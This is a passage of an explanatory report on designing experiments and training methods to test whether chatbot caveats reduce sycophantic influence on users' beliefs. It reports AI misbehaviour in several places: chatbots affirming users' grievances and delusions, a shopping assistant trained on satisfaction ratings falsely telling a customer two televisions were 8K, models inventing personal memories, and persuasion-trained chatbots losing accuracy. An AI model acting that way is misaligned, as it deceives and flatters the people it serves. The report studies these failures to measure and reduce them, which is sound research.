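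Nobody knows who is right in most real conflicts, but researchers can write cases where the evidence is clearly strong or clearly weak. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for sycophancy, includes an example close to Ruth's. A team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help drafting a complaint. The first version has no evidence of intent, while a variation adds a verified message in which the colleague admits to withholding the work.

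Half of the participants could read the case without the message, and half could read it with the message. A good caveat should make the first group less sure of the suspicion and barely affect the second group. The team should still include some real conflicts, because people may defend themselves harder over a real quarrel than over an imagined one.

### What each participant does

1. The participant rates how likely the belief is to be true, from 0 to 100.
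2. Software assigns the participant to an arm at random.
3. The participant chats with the chatbot for about eight rounds.
4. The participant rates the belief again and makes a decision that depends on it, such as whether to send the complaint.
5. The participant rates the chatbot and says what caveat, if any, came with it.
6. Three or four weeks later, the participant rates the belief a third time.
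7. The team explains what instructions the chatbot had.

Researchers should ask about trust only after participants have rated their belief, because questions about trust could themselves act as a warning. They should ask separately whether participants doubted the chatbot and whether they checked what it told them. The main analysis should include people who forgot the caveat, since removing them from only some arms would undo the random assignment.

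Debriefing participants immediately makes a follow-up harder to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues told participants straight after the survey that the chatbot's support was part of the experiment and not a real judgment of them. That explanation is itself a strong caveat, so any later ratings would have reflected both it and the banner. But if researchers delay the debriefing until after the follow-up, some people will spend weeks with an inflated view of their side in a real quarrel. A reasonable compromise is to immediately debrief people who discussed real conflicts, and use only the factual questions and written cases for the follow-up.

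### Four arms

One arm gets a chatbot that affirms the participant's belief, with no caveat. A second gets the same chatbot with a caveat in a banner, and a third gets it with the banner's exact words in its replies instead. A fourth gets a neutral chatbot, which asks about the belief and summarizes what the participant has said without taking a side.

| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Affirming without a caveat and neutral | How much influence the affirmation has |
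| Affirming with and without the banner | How many points the banner removes |
| Affirming with and without the in-turn caveat | How many points the in-turn caveat removes |
| Banner and in-turn caveat | Whether placement matters when the words are the same |
| Either caveat and neutral | How much influence is left |

The neutral arm is what allows the team to state the share of the influence that a caveat removed:

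share removed = (*A* − *C*) ÷ (*A* − *N*)

Here *A* is the average belief after the affirming chat, *C* is the average after the same chat with a caveat, and *N* is the average after the neutral chat. In the first section's invented figures for Ruth's situation, these are 75%, 72% and 60%, so the share is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%.

The rating before the chat can't replace the neutral arm. People may become surer of a grievance just by describing it, or less sure once they see it written down, and a before-and-after comparison would include that change in the chatbot's apparent effect. A neutral conversation includes these effects only if it is about the same belief, so the team should decide in advance whether to use that or a chat about an unrelated topic as its baseline.

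For the in-turn arm, software should add the caveat to replies the model has already written, so that the rest of each reply stays equally affirming. The model will then have no record of the caveat if a user asks about it, unless the software also adds it to the conversation history, which could change later replies. Whichever option the team chooses, it should have people who don't know which arm each reply came from rate a sample of replies for how affirming they are.

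### How many people

The usual formula for the number of people in each arm is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. For a *d* of 0.15, the formula gives 15.7 ÷ 0.0225, or about 700 people per arm. For a *d* of 0.05, one-third the size, it gives about 6,300, or nine times as many.

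| Effect size (*d*) | People per arm to detect it | People per arm to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 6,900 |
| 0.075 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 1,700 |
| 0.15 | 700 | 760 |

The last column is for showing that an effect is smaller than the given size when the true effect is zero.

Whether 700 people per arm is enough depends on how strongly the chatbot influences users. This report's earlier rough estimate is that an affirming chatbot raises people's sense of being in the right by about 0.3 standard deviations. An effect of 0.15 would be half of that, so the experiment could easily miss a caveat that removed a quarter of the influence. Even if a caveat removed half, the 95% interval for the share removed would run from about 20% to 80%.

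If participants rate their belief before the chat as well as after, the team can adjust for where they started, so the experiment needs fewer people. The adjustment multiplies the required number of participants by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the two ratings. If *r* is 0.7, the team needs about half as many people.

Dropouts increase the number of people a study has to recruit. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 2,800 people, or 700 per arm, and had 2,610 left to analyze. A team that needs 700 people per arm at follow-up has to recruit about 930 per arm if a quarter of them don't return.

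### When "not significant" means "no effect"

A non-significant result doesn't show that a caveat does nothing, but researchers often treat it as if it did. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the only basis for the claim was a non-significant result.

To conclude that a caveat has no meaningful effect, a team needs to set equivalence bounds at the smallest effect it would care about in either direction. It can then check, as in the UK experiment on intent disclosures, whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely within those bounds. Combining this check with an ordinary significance test gives four possible results.

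| Significantly different from zero? | Within the bounds? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The caveat has an effect, which may be big enough to matter |
| Yes | Yes | The caveat has an effect, but too small to matter |
| No | Yes | Any effect is too small to matter |
| No | No | The experiment can't tell |

The team must set the bound before it sees any data, because afterwards it could choose one just wide enough to contain the interval. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a bound use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. With 100 people per arm, that gives a bound of 0.41, which is a poor choice for a caveat. Suppose such an experiment estimated the caveat's effect at 0.15. The 90% interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.38, which falls within the bound, so the team would declare the caveat useless even though its best estimate was that the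 caveat removed half of the chatbot's influence.

The test is better designed around the decision the company has to make. If the company would keep a banner that removed at least a quarter of the influence, and the influence measured in a pilot study is 0.3, the bound is a quarter of 0.3, or 0.075. The company would then need about 3,000 people per arm to conclude that the banner is useless, or fewer with the adjustment for first ratings. A company that can't afford this can still run a smaller experiment, but the result may be inconclusive.

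### Whether the caveat is selective

A caveat should lower belief in false claims more than in true ones. In an invented example, people discuss equal numbers of true and false claims with a chatbot that agrees with them, then rate how likely each claim is to be true.

| Caveat | False claims | True claims | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% | 75% | 10 points |
| General | 60% | 70% | 65% | 10 points |
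| Selective | 52% | 78% | 65% | 26 points |

Both caveats lower average belief by 10 points, and both lower belief in false claims. The general caveat would therefore pass a test that measured only average belief or used only false claims. But it isn't selective, because the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones stays at 10 points.

The general caveat even seems to improve calibration here, since people believed 75% of what they had discussed and only half of it was true. That benefit depends on how many of the claims are true. If four out of five were true, average belief without a caveat would be 78%, which is about right, and the general caveat would lower it to 68%.

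*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced false beliefs but also made people more skeptical of accurate information. Misinformation researchers ran into this problem before chatbots became common, and many now measure discernment, the difference between how people rate true and false items, as *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* explains.

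People may already lean towards doubting too much, at least with news. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which pools data from 194,438 people in 40 countries, participants were somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news (*d* = 0.32). But they had nothing personal at stake in most of those headlines, so people may not doubt too much when a chatbot agrees with them.

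A study can also create the skepticism it measures if it shows participants more false items than true ones, according to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*. A team should use equal numbers of each, then reweight the averages to match the proportions of true and false claims its own chatbot produces.

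Testing selectivity takes more people because it means comparing the caveat's effect on true claims with its effect on false ones. If each person discusses one claim, detecting a difference of 0.15 between the two effects takes about 2,800 people per arm, four times the usual number. Having everyone discuss one true and one false claim at least halves the number needed, unless people who believe one tend to doubt the other. But participants then see the caveat twice and may pay less attention the second time.

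### How tests mislead

Even a large experiment can give the wrong answer. Each of these problems leaves a sign that a team can look for.

| Problem | Why it misleads | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Trust stands in for belief | A caveat can change one without the other | Trust falls but belief ratings stay the same, or the reverse |
| Participants already discount the chatbot | There is little influence to remove | The affirming and neutral arms end up close together |
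| One short session | People may forget the caveat or learn to ignore it | The effect shrinks at the follow-up or in later sessions |
| Paid volunteers | They may read more carefully than ordinary users | They remember the caveat far more often than the product's users do |
| Simulated users | Their reactions depend on how someone designed them | They don't reproduce the results of experiments with people |

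If the affirming and neutral arms hardly differ, the team should not interpret the other results, because there was little influence for a caveat to remove. An equivalence test would then show only that the participants were hard to influence.

Paid volunteers also have less freedom to leave. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required two rounds of chat before participants could continue the survey, and they note that in a real campaign people could ignore the chatbot or leave sooner. A caveat might work mainly by making people close the chat, and an experiment with compulsory rounds would miss this. Such an experiment could also overstate a caveat's effect if ordinary users never read it.

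The session should be long enough for participants to become familiar with the caveat. If a company expects people to use its chatbot every day, a better test would have participants return for several chats over a few weeks, with the same caveat each time. The team could then check whether the caveat still had an effect in the last chat.

### What simulated users can do

Simulated users are cheaper than human participants but should not replace them. In each of the 500 scenarios in *FIGS*, a language model plays the user and sends five messages, following a plan but reacting to what the chatbot writes. Another model then scores the chatbot's replies for sycophancy and, separately, for how well they acknowledge the user's feelings.

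When preparing an experiment, a team can use this method to check that the chatbot is equally affirming in every arm, or to find out whether it drops its caveats when a user keeps pushing. It helps to score agreement and empathy separately, because a chatbot told to give caveats might become colder but stay just as agreeable.

The scores rate the chatbot's replies and don't measure anyone's beliefs. Pulipaka and colleagues also decide in advance how persistent the simulated user will be, so it accepts correction in low-severity scenarios and presses repeatedly in high-severity ones. If a team tested a caveat on users like these, the result would largely reflect how the team had instructed them to behave.

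In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) also say that existing tests with simulated users rely on "implicit theories of user behavior", and they suggest training simulators on real conversations. That should make the messages more realistic, but researchers would still have to show that simulated users respond to caveats as people do. They could check this by rerunning a published experiment with simulated users. In the banner experiment, "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on people, so a simulated user whose stated confidence drops sharply after reading those words is a poor substitute for a real one.

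### What real transcripts add

Transcripts let researchers study conversations that an ethics board would not let them create. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, many of whom came from a support group. The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as a chatbot endorsing a delusion or a user expressing isolation. They then used a language model to apply the codes to every message.

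Averaged across participants, the chatbots gave positive affirmation in about 65% of their messages. They attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, about as many as an eight-round experiment, but the longest had 5,067. Such experiments therefore resemble many of the chats but provide little evidence about the longest ones.

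None of the 28 codes counts caveats, so the study doesn't measure how often the chatbots gave them or what users did next. The closest codes are for discouraging harm. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4% of cases. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7%. The second figure is especially uncertain, because human raters checked ten messages that the model had labelled as discouraging violence and agreed with only three of the labels.

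The study ends with a message from a user who tells the chatbot "you're just an AI", forgives it for possibly lying, and promises not to abandon it after one fight. This user already accepted that the chatbot was an AI, so they would have learned nothing new from an identity reminder.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports of harm, about half from users and the rest from people who knew them. The chatbot had validated the user's beliefs in 59 reports and challenged them in three. There were probably more than three challenges, because people wrote these accounts from memory and no one systematically asked them about challenges. A challenge also isn't quite the same as a caveat.

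Counting caveats in transcripts would be difficult. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants graded chatbots' replies in delusional conversations. One assistant wrote that GPT-5 tried to separate the possible from the "insane" but "still keeps entertaining the ideas". A simple count would include the caveat but not the affirmation around it.

Even a perfect count of caveats could not show whether they change what users believe. Suppose a chatbot reminds users that it is an AI mainly when they write something alarming. Those users might go on to write more delusional messages than others even if every reminder helped a little, so the reminders would look harmful. If the chatbot instead reminded mainly users who had begun to doubt it, useless reminders would look effective. The sample is also biased, because people who returned to reality in the first week thanks to a caveat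 would have had little reason to join a support group and donate their logs.

Mehta and colleagues used nearly the same messages to test whether a chatbot's delusional statements helped predict the user's later ones, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predicted. The chatbot's statements did help, which fits the idea that chatbots influence users and don't merely echo them. But logs can't rule out that something they don't record, such as a run of sleepless nights, drove both. The researchers also modelled only endorsements of delusions, and they call for work on what happens after a chatbot refuses or corrects the user.

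They found that the strongest influence in the logs was that of the chatbot's own earlier messages on its later ones, so a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep endorsing it. A team testing an in-turn caveat should therefore continue the chat for several rounds afterward, to see whether the chatbot goes straight back to affirming the user's belief and whether that belief regains strength.

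Transcripts can also be used to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave models 589 real conversation histories from 18 of these users and scored the models' next replies. Longer histories made several kinds of harmful reply more common. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, which rose to 41.1% with 350 extra earlier messages. A company that checks its caveats only in fresh chats could miss a similar decline in long ones.

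Each history continues with the original messages, so the new replies never affect what the user writes next. The method can therefore test whether a model gives a caveat late in a long conversation, but not how anyone responds to it. It also makes new models look better than they are, because Moore and colleagues deliberately chose histories in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. The original replies were delusional 86.2% of the time. When the researchers reran GPT-4o on the same histories, the rate was 50.3%, even though GPT-4o had written most of the original replies. A team should therefore compare a new model with a fresh run of the old one.

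Logs become much stronger evidence if a company randomly chooses which users see a caveat. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides criteria that could help measure the outcome, such as whether a user writes that a false belief has deepened, reports acting on it, or expresses regret for having trusted the chatbot. The company could count such statements in both groups and send a short belief survey to a random sample, since many users never type what they believe. It should get independent ethical review first and leave out users who show signs of crisis.

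## How to train caveats by their effect on the user

A company that can measure how a caveat affects people's beliefs can train its model on that measurement. The usual training methods score the text of a reply instead, so the model learns to write caveats that look right to whoever scores them but may not change what a user like Ruth believes.

### How models learn their caveats now

Chatbots learn much of their manner from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict the raters' choices, then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

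*The Polite Liar* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that training on human ratings teaches models to sound confident. Raters tend to mark down replies that admit uncertainty, and they often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to a hedged one that is right, because the confident answer seems more complete. Rathi and colleagues also mention people's preference for certainty as a possible cause of overconfident wording. Companies rarely publish their preference data, so it is hard to know how strongly this preference affects current models.

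Scoring can also encourage caveats, whether or not they affect users. If a company tells raters to check that medical answers contain a disclaimer, any disclaimer earns the reward, including one that users skip. A rater might credit Ruth's chatbot with modesty for writing "but I am only an AI" without anyone checking whether she is still sure about her colleague.

Asking users for ratings doesn't solve the problem. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained shopping assistants on satisfaction ratings that simulated customers gave right after the chat. Satisfaction rose during training, but the benefit to customers fell until, on average, they would have been better off buying nothing. One assistant falsely told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options were 8K. Ruth would probably also give high marks to a chatbot that agreed with her.

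### Scoring what the reader believes

The alternative is to show someone the reply, ask how likely they now think a claim is, and compare their answer with the truth. A common way to do this is the Brier score:

penalty = (belief − outcome)²

The Brier score is a penalty that counts the outcome as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest probabilities do best on average. If a chatbot has good reason to think a claim is 70% likely, its expected penalty is 0.21 if it leaves the reader at 70%, and 0.30 if it leaves the reader certain the claim is true.

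In this invented example, a chatbot discusses many claims, half of which are true. Readers give every claim a 0.82 probability of being true after a plain affirmation and 0.55 after a hedged one.

| What the chatbot does | Penalty on true claims | Penalty on false claims | Mean penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms everything | 0.032 | 0.672 | 0.352 |
| Hedges everything | 0.203 | 0.303 | 0.253 |
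| Hedges only the false claims | 0.032 | 0.303 | 0.167 |

Hedging everything beats plain affirmation because it fixes the readers' average overconfidence. If readers hold the same belief *b* about every claim, and a share *p* of the claims is true, then:

mean penalty = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*b* − *p*)²

With half the claims true, the first term is 0.25. Plain affirmation adds (0.82 − 0.5)², or about 0.102, while a blanket hedge adds only 0.0025. But no blanket hedge can bring the total below 0.25, because readers believe the false claims as much as the true ones. The selective chatbot brings it well below 0.25 by giving readers a reason to believe the true claims more.

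The result depends on what share of the claims are true. If 80% were true, plain affirmation would score 0.160 and the blanket hedge 0.223, so hedging everything would make readers worse off. The selective hedge would still have the best score, 0.086. A company that trains its model mainly on cases where the user is wrong will therefore reward too much hedging.

A real chatbot can't hedge only the false claims, because it can't reliably identify them. If it hedged 75% of the false claims and 12.5% of the true ones, as in the example in the section on hedges, it would score 0.224 when half the claims are true. That is only a little better than hedging everything, so training may not lead to selective hedging unless the model detects its own mistakes fairly well.

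### Rewarding a reader's forecasts

Much of this approach goes back to *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024). Earlier researchers had called a model linguistically calibrated if the confidence it expressed matched how often it was right. Band and colleagues instead call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts.

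They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in these steps:

1. They turned trivia questions into broad requests, such as to write a paragraph about the topic.
2. The model wrote eight paragraphs for each request. A stronger model merged them into one, and expressed more confidence in claims that appeared in more of the eight.
3. They trained the small model on the merged paragraphs, so it learned to attach phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence" to particular claims.
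4. The model wrote new paragraphs. A simulated reader saw each paragraph and the original question, and gave a probability for each possible answer.
5. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. They repeated the last two steps many times.

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, and it penalizes confident mistakes severely. The reward is −0.22 if the reader assigns the right answer a probability of 80%, and −2.30 if the reader assigns it 10%.

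Human readers then made forecasts from paragraphs on about 1,000 trivia questions. The researchers measured calibration error by grouping the forecasts by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Readers' accuracy | Readers' calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Merged paragraphs only | 57.4% | 0.163 |
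| Merged paragraphs, then reader's forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Calibration improved greatly, and readers did not become less accurate. Most of the improvement came from training on the merged paragraphs, before any simulated reader had scored the text. Training with the forecast-based reward reduced the error by a further 0.047, and the confidence intervals of the two results overlap slightly.

These results probably overstate how much ordinary users would gain. The researchers told readers to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew. Readers therefore treated paragraphs without hedges as certain, and the error of 0.404 is 100% minus their accuracy of 59.6%. Ordinary users would have had some doubts anyway. The researchers also removed the answers of five of their 15 annotators, whose agreement with Claude, the simulated reader, had dropped sharply. The study shows that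 careful people can use such hedges when asked to, but it doesn't show that users do.

The benefit also shrank on topics further from trivia. The simulated reader's calibration error was 0.342 on biomedical questions, compared with 0.108 on trivia, though the model rewarded only for correct answers did much worse on the biomedical questions (0.620). The benefit may be smaller still for a topic like a quarrel at work, which is even further from trivia.

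### Training against a listener

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used a simpler reader that only accepts or rejects an answer. A speaker model wrote ten answers to each of thousands of trivia questions. A listener model then judged the answers with the key words blanked out, so it had to go by how confident they sounded. The researchers ranked the results in this order:

1. A right answer that the listener accepted, or a wrong answer that the listener rejected
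2. A right answer that the listener rejected
3. A wrong answer that the listener accepted

They trained the speaker to prefer higher-ranked answers to lower-ranked ones. The ranking reflects a value judgment that misleading people is worse than failing to convince them. A company could reasonably choose a different ranking for, say, instructions in an emergency.

Five people then judged answers to 100 trivia questions, leaving out questions they already knew the answer to. Training the model made them more selective. They accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers before the training and 17 of 41 after it, while the number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 of 37 to 30 of 37.

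Some of that improvement probably came from the model refusing to answer, since people can reject "I don't know" whether or not the model hedges well. In automated tests, it gave no answer to about a quarter of the questions after training, compared with fewer than 1% before. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were only five annotators.

The trained model hedged more when it was wrong, but it also sounded surer when it was right, with more detail and a more authoritative tone. It added "Duh" to one correct answer about Pearl Harbor. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this off-putting. It also shows an advantage of scoring replies by their effect on the reader, because everything in the reply counts. A rater might give a chatbot credit for a hedge that the rest of the reply undermines, but the chatbot would get no credit for that hedge if it were scored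 on what a listener believed and the listener came away convinced.

### Calibrating the model and not the reader

Several later methods have concentrated on the confidence that the model expresses and left out the reader's response. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, started from a problem in training models to reason. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a wild guess costs nothing, so the model learns to guess confidently. They had the model state its confidence *q* with each answer, and added a Brier penalty:

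reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer earns −0.81 if given with 90% confidence and −0.01 if given with 10% confidence. The researchers proved that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

The proof doesn't work with a logarithmic penalty, because the model could score higher by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Band and colleagues could use a logarithm because their reader had to put probability on the right answer, and a deliberately wrong paragraph would not help the reader do that.

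On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was about the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On other kinds of question, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46. But *q* is the confidence the model states. If Ruth takes "70% confident" to mean nearly certain, her beliefs can be miscalibrated even when the model is perfectly calibrated. A company could replace *q* with the reader's belief, but the proof would no longer apply directly, because the model can't choose how a reader interprets its stated confidence.

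In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a confidence that matches their internal confidence. They estimated internal confidence from how consistently a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Another model then turned the stated numbers into natural hedges. Human judges preferred these to the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons on average, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. The judges were rating the text, so the comparisons didn't measure whether the hedges changed what they believed.

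Internal confidence is also a poor guide when a chatbot is sycophantic. If Ruth asks ten times whether her colleague acted on purpose and the chatbot answers yes every time, it will count as very confident, even though it has only shown that it reliably agrees with her. Liu and colleagues guard against consistent mistakes by also rewarding calibration against known answers, but Ruth's question has no known answer.

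Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, account more directly for how readers interpret caveats. They built a lexicon that links hedging phrases to how confident each one makes a statement sound. Each entry is a range of values rather than a single number, because readers disagree. For example, two phrases can both average 60%, but nearly everyone might read one as about 60%, while some people read the other as 30% and others as 90%.

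Their system estimates how confident a reply sounds, then corrects that figure using data on how often such replies are right. It finds phrases in a lexicon that match the corrected figure, and an editing model rewrites the reply with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds of question the system had been fitted to. A company could use it with a chatbot it can't retrain, because the system only edits the replies. But language models judged how confident each phrase in the lexicon sounds, so the lexicon is accurate only if human readers would judge the phrases similarly.

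### A reader who heeds hedges too well

Training takes far more judgments than it is practical to collect from people, so these methods use simulated readers. In the invented example, a hedge lowered readers' confidence in a claim to 0.55. If simulated readers respond that way but real people's confidence only falls to 0.75, hedging only the false claims would score 0.297 instead of 0.167, and about 70% of the expected improvement would disappear.

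That kind of mismatch is plausible, since first-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by only about six percentage points in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues. In the tests by Band and colleagues, people's confidence after reading the final model's paragraphs had a correlation of 0.63 with that of Claude, the simulated reader. The correlation between people was 0.89 on a small subset of paragraphs that more than one person read. So the human readers largely agreed about what the text conveyed, and Claude partly missed it, even though many of the hedges were plain percentages.

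Vaguer wording should make this worse. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared human ratings of 115 expressions of uncertainty with how language models use them. Models often wrote "possible" when they were much more certain than people take the word to mean. A simulated reader built from such a model could easily have the same bias, though this is evidence about how models write, not how they read. A single reader model also won't suit everyone. The bilingual people Rathi and colleagues studied took hedges less seriously in Japanese than in English.

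Real users may not learn how often a chatbot's hedged claims are wrong, either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people got advice from chatbots that researchers had set up to be always right, always wrong or right half the time. They relied more on the accurate chatbots than on the inaccurate ones only if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Ruth may never find out what her colleague intended, so she has little chance to notice that the chatbot's hedged claims are wrong more often than its other claims.

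This failure has occurred if the penalty falls for the simulated reader but hardly changes for a sample of people who read the same replies. A company can then refit the simulated reader to people's answers. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which measures what people learn from science news, shows one way to do this. The researchers sorted human participants into five types by what they already knew, how often they said they didn't know, and how much they learned. They created simulated readers in the same proportions and adjusted them until their answers were distributed like the participants' answers. The simulated readers also had to answer without the article in front of them, as people do. The company would need to repeat the comparison with people during training, because a model trained to score well will drift towards wording that the simulated reader misjudges.

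### Hedging everything

In the invented example, selective hedging widens the gap between readers' belief in true claims and in false ones to 27 points, while blanket hedging leaves it at zero. Blanket hedging can still look successful because it lowers the average penalty.

Calibration error can miss this problem completely. Band and colleagues point out that a model would have a calibration error of zero if it gave its average accuracy as its confidence in every claim, such as 50% when half its claims were true. They therefore checked that their model's confidence covered a wide range and that accuracy rose with confidence.

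The formula for a uniform belief also gives a simple test of a trained model. The best possible blanket hedge scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half the claims are true and 0.16 when 80% are. If the model can't beat that score with human readers on new claims, it hasn't helped them tell which claims to doubt.

### Steering belief

A reward based on what a reader believes doesn't depend on how the reader came to believe it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest warning. It used 56,283 political conversations with real people to train a reward model to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

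This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale, and raised one small model from about 6 points to about 9. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Across the experiments, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

They aimed to persuade people in a chosen direction. A Brier reward is safer because it penalizes a chatbot for convincing people of something false. But it doesn't penalize false evidence for a true claim, because it scores what the reader believes and ignores the reason. The untrained models in *LACIE* already did something similar when they invented personal memories, such as having seen a film in the theater, to back up an answer. A chatbot that has learned to be convincing will also mislead people more effectively than before when it misjudges a claim.

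To detect this, a company should fact-check the supporting claims in replies throughout training. If readers' beliefs about the tested claims improve while the rest of the text becomes less accurate, the model is learning to steer readers. The company should also control who can change the training target, because someone could replace "true" with "good for sales" without changing anything else in the method.

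### Questions with no known answer

Nobody can calculate a Brier penalty for Ruth's belief about her colleague, because only the colleague knows the truth. Rewarding any caveat that makes her less sure would train a chatbot to talk people out of justified suspicions as readily as unfounded ones. The written cases from the section on testing would reveal this failure.

Those written cases can also supply the training data, because their writers decide what happened. Verdicts from online forums are a weaker substitute, since training on them would reward a chatbot for persuading users to adopt the forum's opinion. Training could also score beliefs that Ruth can check. She could estimate the chance that other people were also left off the invitation, and then find out. A caveat that made her estimate more accurate would have helped her judge a fact that bears on the motive.

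Liang and colleagues take another approach to advice that leads to a decision: they simulate what happens after the user acts, and only then collect a rating. In their shopping experiments, a chatbot couldn't raise its score through false hopes, because the simulated outcome didn't depend on what it said about the products. The method reversed the decline in customers' true benefit in these experiments, and in a separate study with real people it improved their results and satisfaction.

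Simulating what happens after Ruth sends her complaint would be much harder. In the shop, a table of product features showed whether a television had 8K resolution. For Ruth, the simulator would have to invent the colleague's motive from her story alone.

### Training on real people's beliefs

No published work appears to have trained a chatbot's use of caveats by measuring what real users believe after an affirming conversation. Band et al. and Stengel-Eskin et al. trained with simulated readers and tested people on trivia, where nobody had a reason to prefer one answer. Hackenburg et al. used real changes of opinion, but their chatbots were meant to persuade people of a position.

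A company that wanted to train caveats this way could start with affirming conversations about factual questions and written cases. It would keep each affirming reply fixed, have a model write several possible caveats for it, and show each participant one at random. Limiting each caveat to a sentence or two would leave less room for steering. The company could then fit a simulated reader to the participants' beliefs, train the caveat writer with a Brier penalty, and test the result on new people, including some with real conflicts.

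The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. Detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations takes about 700 people per arm, so comparing each of 20 caveats with no caveat would take nearly 15,000 people. A fitted reader helps by pooling data across caveats with similar wording, but its predictions will be rough if the true effects are as small as those of the sycophancy banners.

Because of the sleeper effect, a caveat that gets a high reward right after the chat may do little a few weeks later. The company should therefore ask some participants again after a few weeks and include their answers when fitting the simulated reader.

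## Changing the affirming reply instead of adding a caveat

Ibrahim and colleagues found that their banners had no clear effect on what people believed about their own conflicts, and suggested changing the chatbot's replies instead. A reply could include several perspectives, or the chatbot could act more like an interviewer and ask questions to help users think before it validates anything. They didn't test either idea. Other experiments show that a different reply can change beliefs far more than a warning does, but the best evidence comes from a chatbot that told users they were wrong.

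### One reply, three rewrites

Suppose Ruth has just told the chatbot about the curt email. The table shows an affirming reply and three ways to rewrite it.

| Version | What Ruth reads |
|---|---|
| Affirming reply | "That sounds hurtful. First the invitation and now this email. Your colleague is pushing you out, and you're right to trust your instincts." |
| Appended caveat | The same reply, followed by "But I'm an AI, and I may take your side even when you're wrong." |
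| Missing perspective | "That sounds hurtful. Your colleague may be pushing you out, but an old invitation list and a busy morning would explain the same two things. I've only heard your side, so I can't tell which it is." |
| Questions | "That sounds hurtful. Is anyone else missing from the invitation? Does your colleague write short emails to other people too?" |

The appended caveat leaves the accusation and the praise in place, so Ruth has to work out how far to discount them. The reply that adds the missing perspective leaves out the accusation and gives her another explanation for the facts, which helped in the minibus experiment. It also includes a caveat ("I've only heard your side"), so a company can improve its replies and still use caveats.

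Questions leave more of the thinking to Ruth, so the chatbot's choice of question matters. In earlier research, people who came up with alternative explanations relied on the retracted information as much as before. "Could there be another explanation?" is therefore probably weaker than a question about who else is missing, which Ruth can check. Questions can also be sycophantic. For example, "Has your colleague done this kind of thing before?" would prompt her to search her old emails for more hostility.

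### What different replies do to people

In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, the difference in how right people felt after talking to the approving or disapproving chatbot was several times the estimated effect of the longer sycophancy banner. But the disapproving chatbot gave a verdict as well as another perspective. In a chat shown by The Decoder, about a user who had not invited a sibling, it called the exclusion unjustified and pushed the user to consider the other side. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra perspective from that of the verdict. A chatbot that gave everyone such verdicts would also talk people out of correct beliefs.

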